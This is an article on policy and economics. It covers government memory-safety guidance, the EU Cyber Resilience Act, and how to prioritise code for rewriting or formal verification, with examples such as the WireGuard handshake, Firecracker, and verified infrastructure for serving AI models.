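Funding for a translation or a proof needs to continue after the work is finished. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, an experimental verified implementation of the encryption protocol TLS, but most programs still use OpenSSL, partly because switching would mean rewriting the code that calls the library. A funder that wants people to use a new library should make sure it keeps the old interface, as Google did, and pay somebody to maintain it for years.

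### What governments ask for

American guidance on memory safety is voluntary for most companies. In 2023, CISA and its partners asked software makers to publish roadmaps for moving to memory-safe languages, and warned of an "increase in the amount of up-front work". In *Product Security Bad Practices*, CISA and the FBI later asked makers of existing products in unsafe languages to publish a roadmap by January 1, 2026. The roadmap should start with the most important code, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. The request doesn't cover products whose support ends before 2030, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

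The guide that CISA and the National Security Agency published in June 2025 encourages companies to adopt memory-safe languages gradually, by using them for new code and for the riskiest components. It doesn't demand that they rewrite everything. Google took a similar approach with Android.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, but it doesn't require any particular programming language. Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever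 is higher.

The Act also changes who is responsible for volunteers' code. Volunteers who don't make money from their software are exempt, but a company that builds a free library into a product must check it with due care. If the company finds a vulnerability in the library, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. These duties make a neglected C library more expensive to use, which gives companies a reason to share the cost of replacing it, although the Act doesn't force anyone to pay for a rewrite.

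In the decision rule, the Act increases the part of *D* that falls on the manufacturer. The American roadmaps have a weaker effect, because they mainly let customers compare suppliers' plans.

### Which code to treat first

A limited budget is best spent on the code with the largest (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *D* per dollar. In practice, that favours small pieces of code that read data from strangers, run with high privileges and have many users.

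Wallach would start with parsers, the code that turns incoming bytes into a program's own data. He says hand-written parsers in C and C++ are "arguably" the source of 80 percent of catalogued vulnerabilities, but that figure is a guess. His reasoning is still sound, because every outside attacker has to send the program something, and a parser usually reads it first. A safe language doesn't fix a parser that misreads its input, which matters because, as Wallach notes, programs make security decisions based on what their parsers return.

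*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends formally verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. Its candidates include zlib, the curl library, SQLite and two virtual machine monitors, Amazon's Firecracker and Linux's KVM. The monitors are especially good candidates because their purpose is to isolate different users' virtual machines from each other. Firecracker is already written in Rust, so a proof would mainly address unsafe code and logic bugs.

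RAND, an American research institute, has funded an attempt to verify something much smaller. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to verify the WireGuard handshake in the Linux kernel, which is about 1,200 lines of code. WireGuard sets up encrypted connections between computers. Galois, a formal methods company, will use the proof assistant Rocq, and its partner Math, Inc. will use another, Lean. They want to prove that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol, and to finish in days or weeks, where such work used to take years. If they fail, they will publish what stopped them.

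WireGuard's handshake fits the rule well because it reads messages from the open internet, runs inside the kernel and protects VPNs, private 5G networks and industrial control systems. Even at seL4's old price of $362 a line, verifying 1,200 lines would cost about $430,000. Assuming the proof reduced the chance of a serious attack by just 1 percentage point, it would be worth doing if such an attack would cause more than $43 million in damage.

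RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* similarly recommends designing the data centres that run AI models with as few features as possible, and using formal methods for the parts that need the most assurance. Fewer features leave less to verify, and the centres' software is meant to stay fixed, so its proofs would seldom need repair. The restrictions make such centres unsuitable for most customers, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

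Most AI services need to be more flexible than that. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees. The British research agency ARIA funds the project, which includes researchers from Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. They want to prevent attacks that shut the service down, and failures that let one customer reach another's data when both share a processor. Memory safety would help prevent both but would not rule either out.
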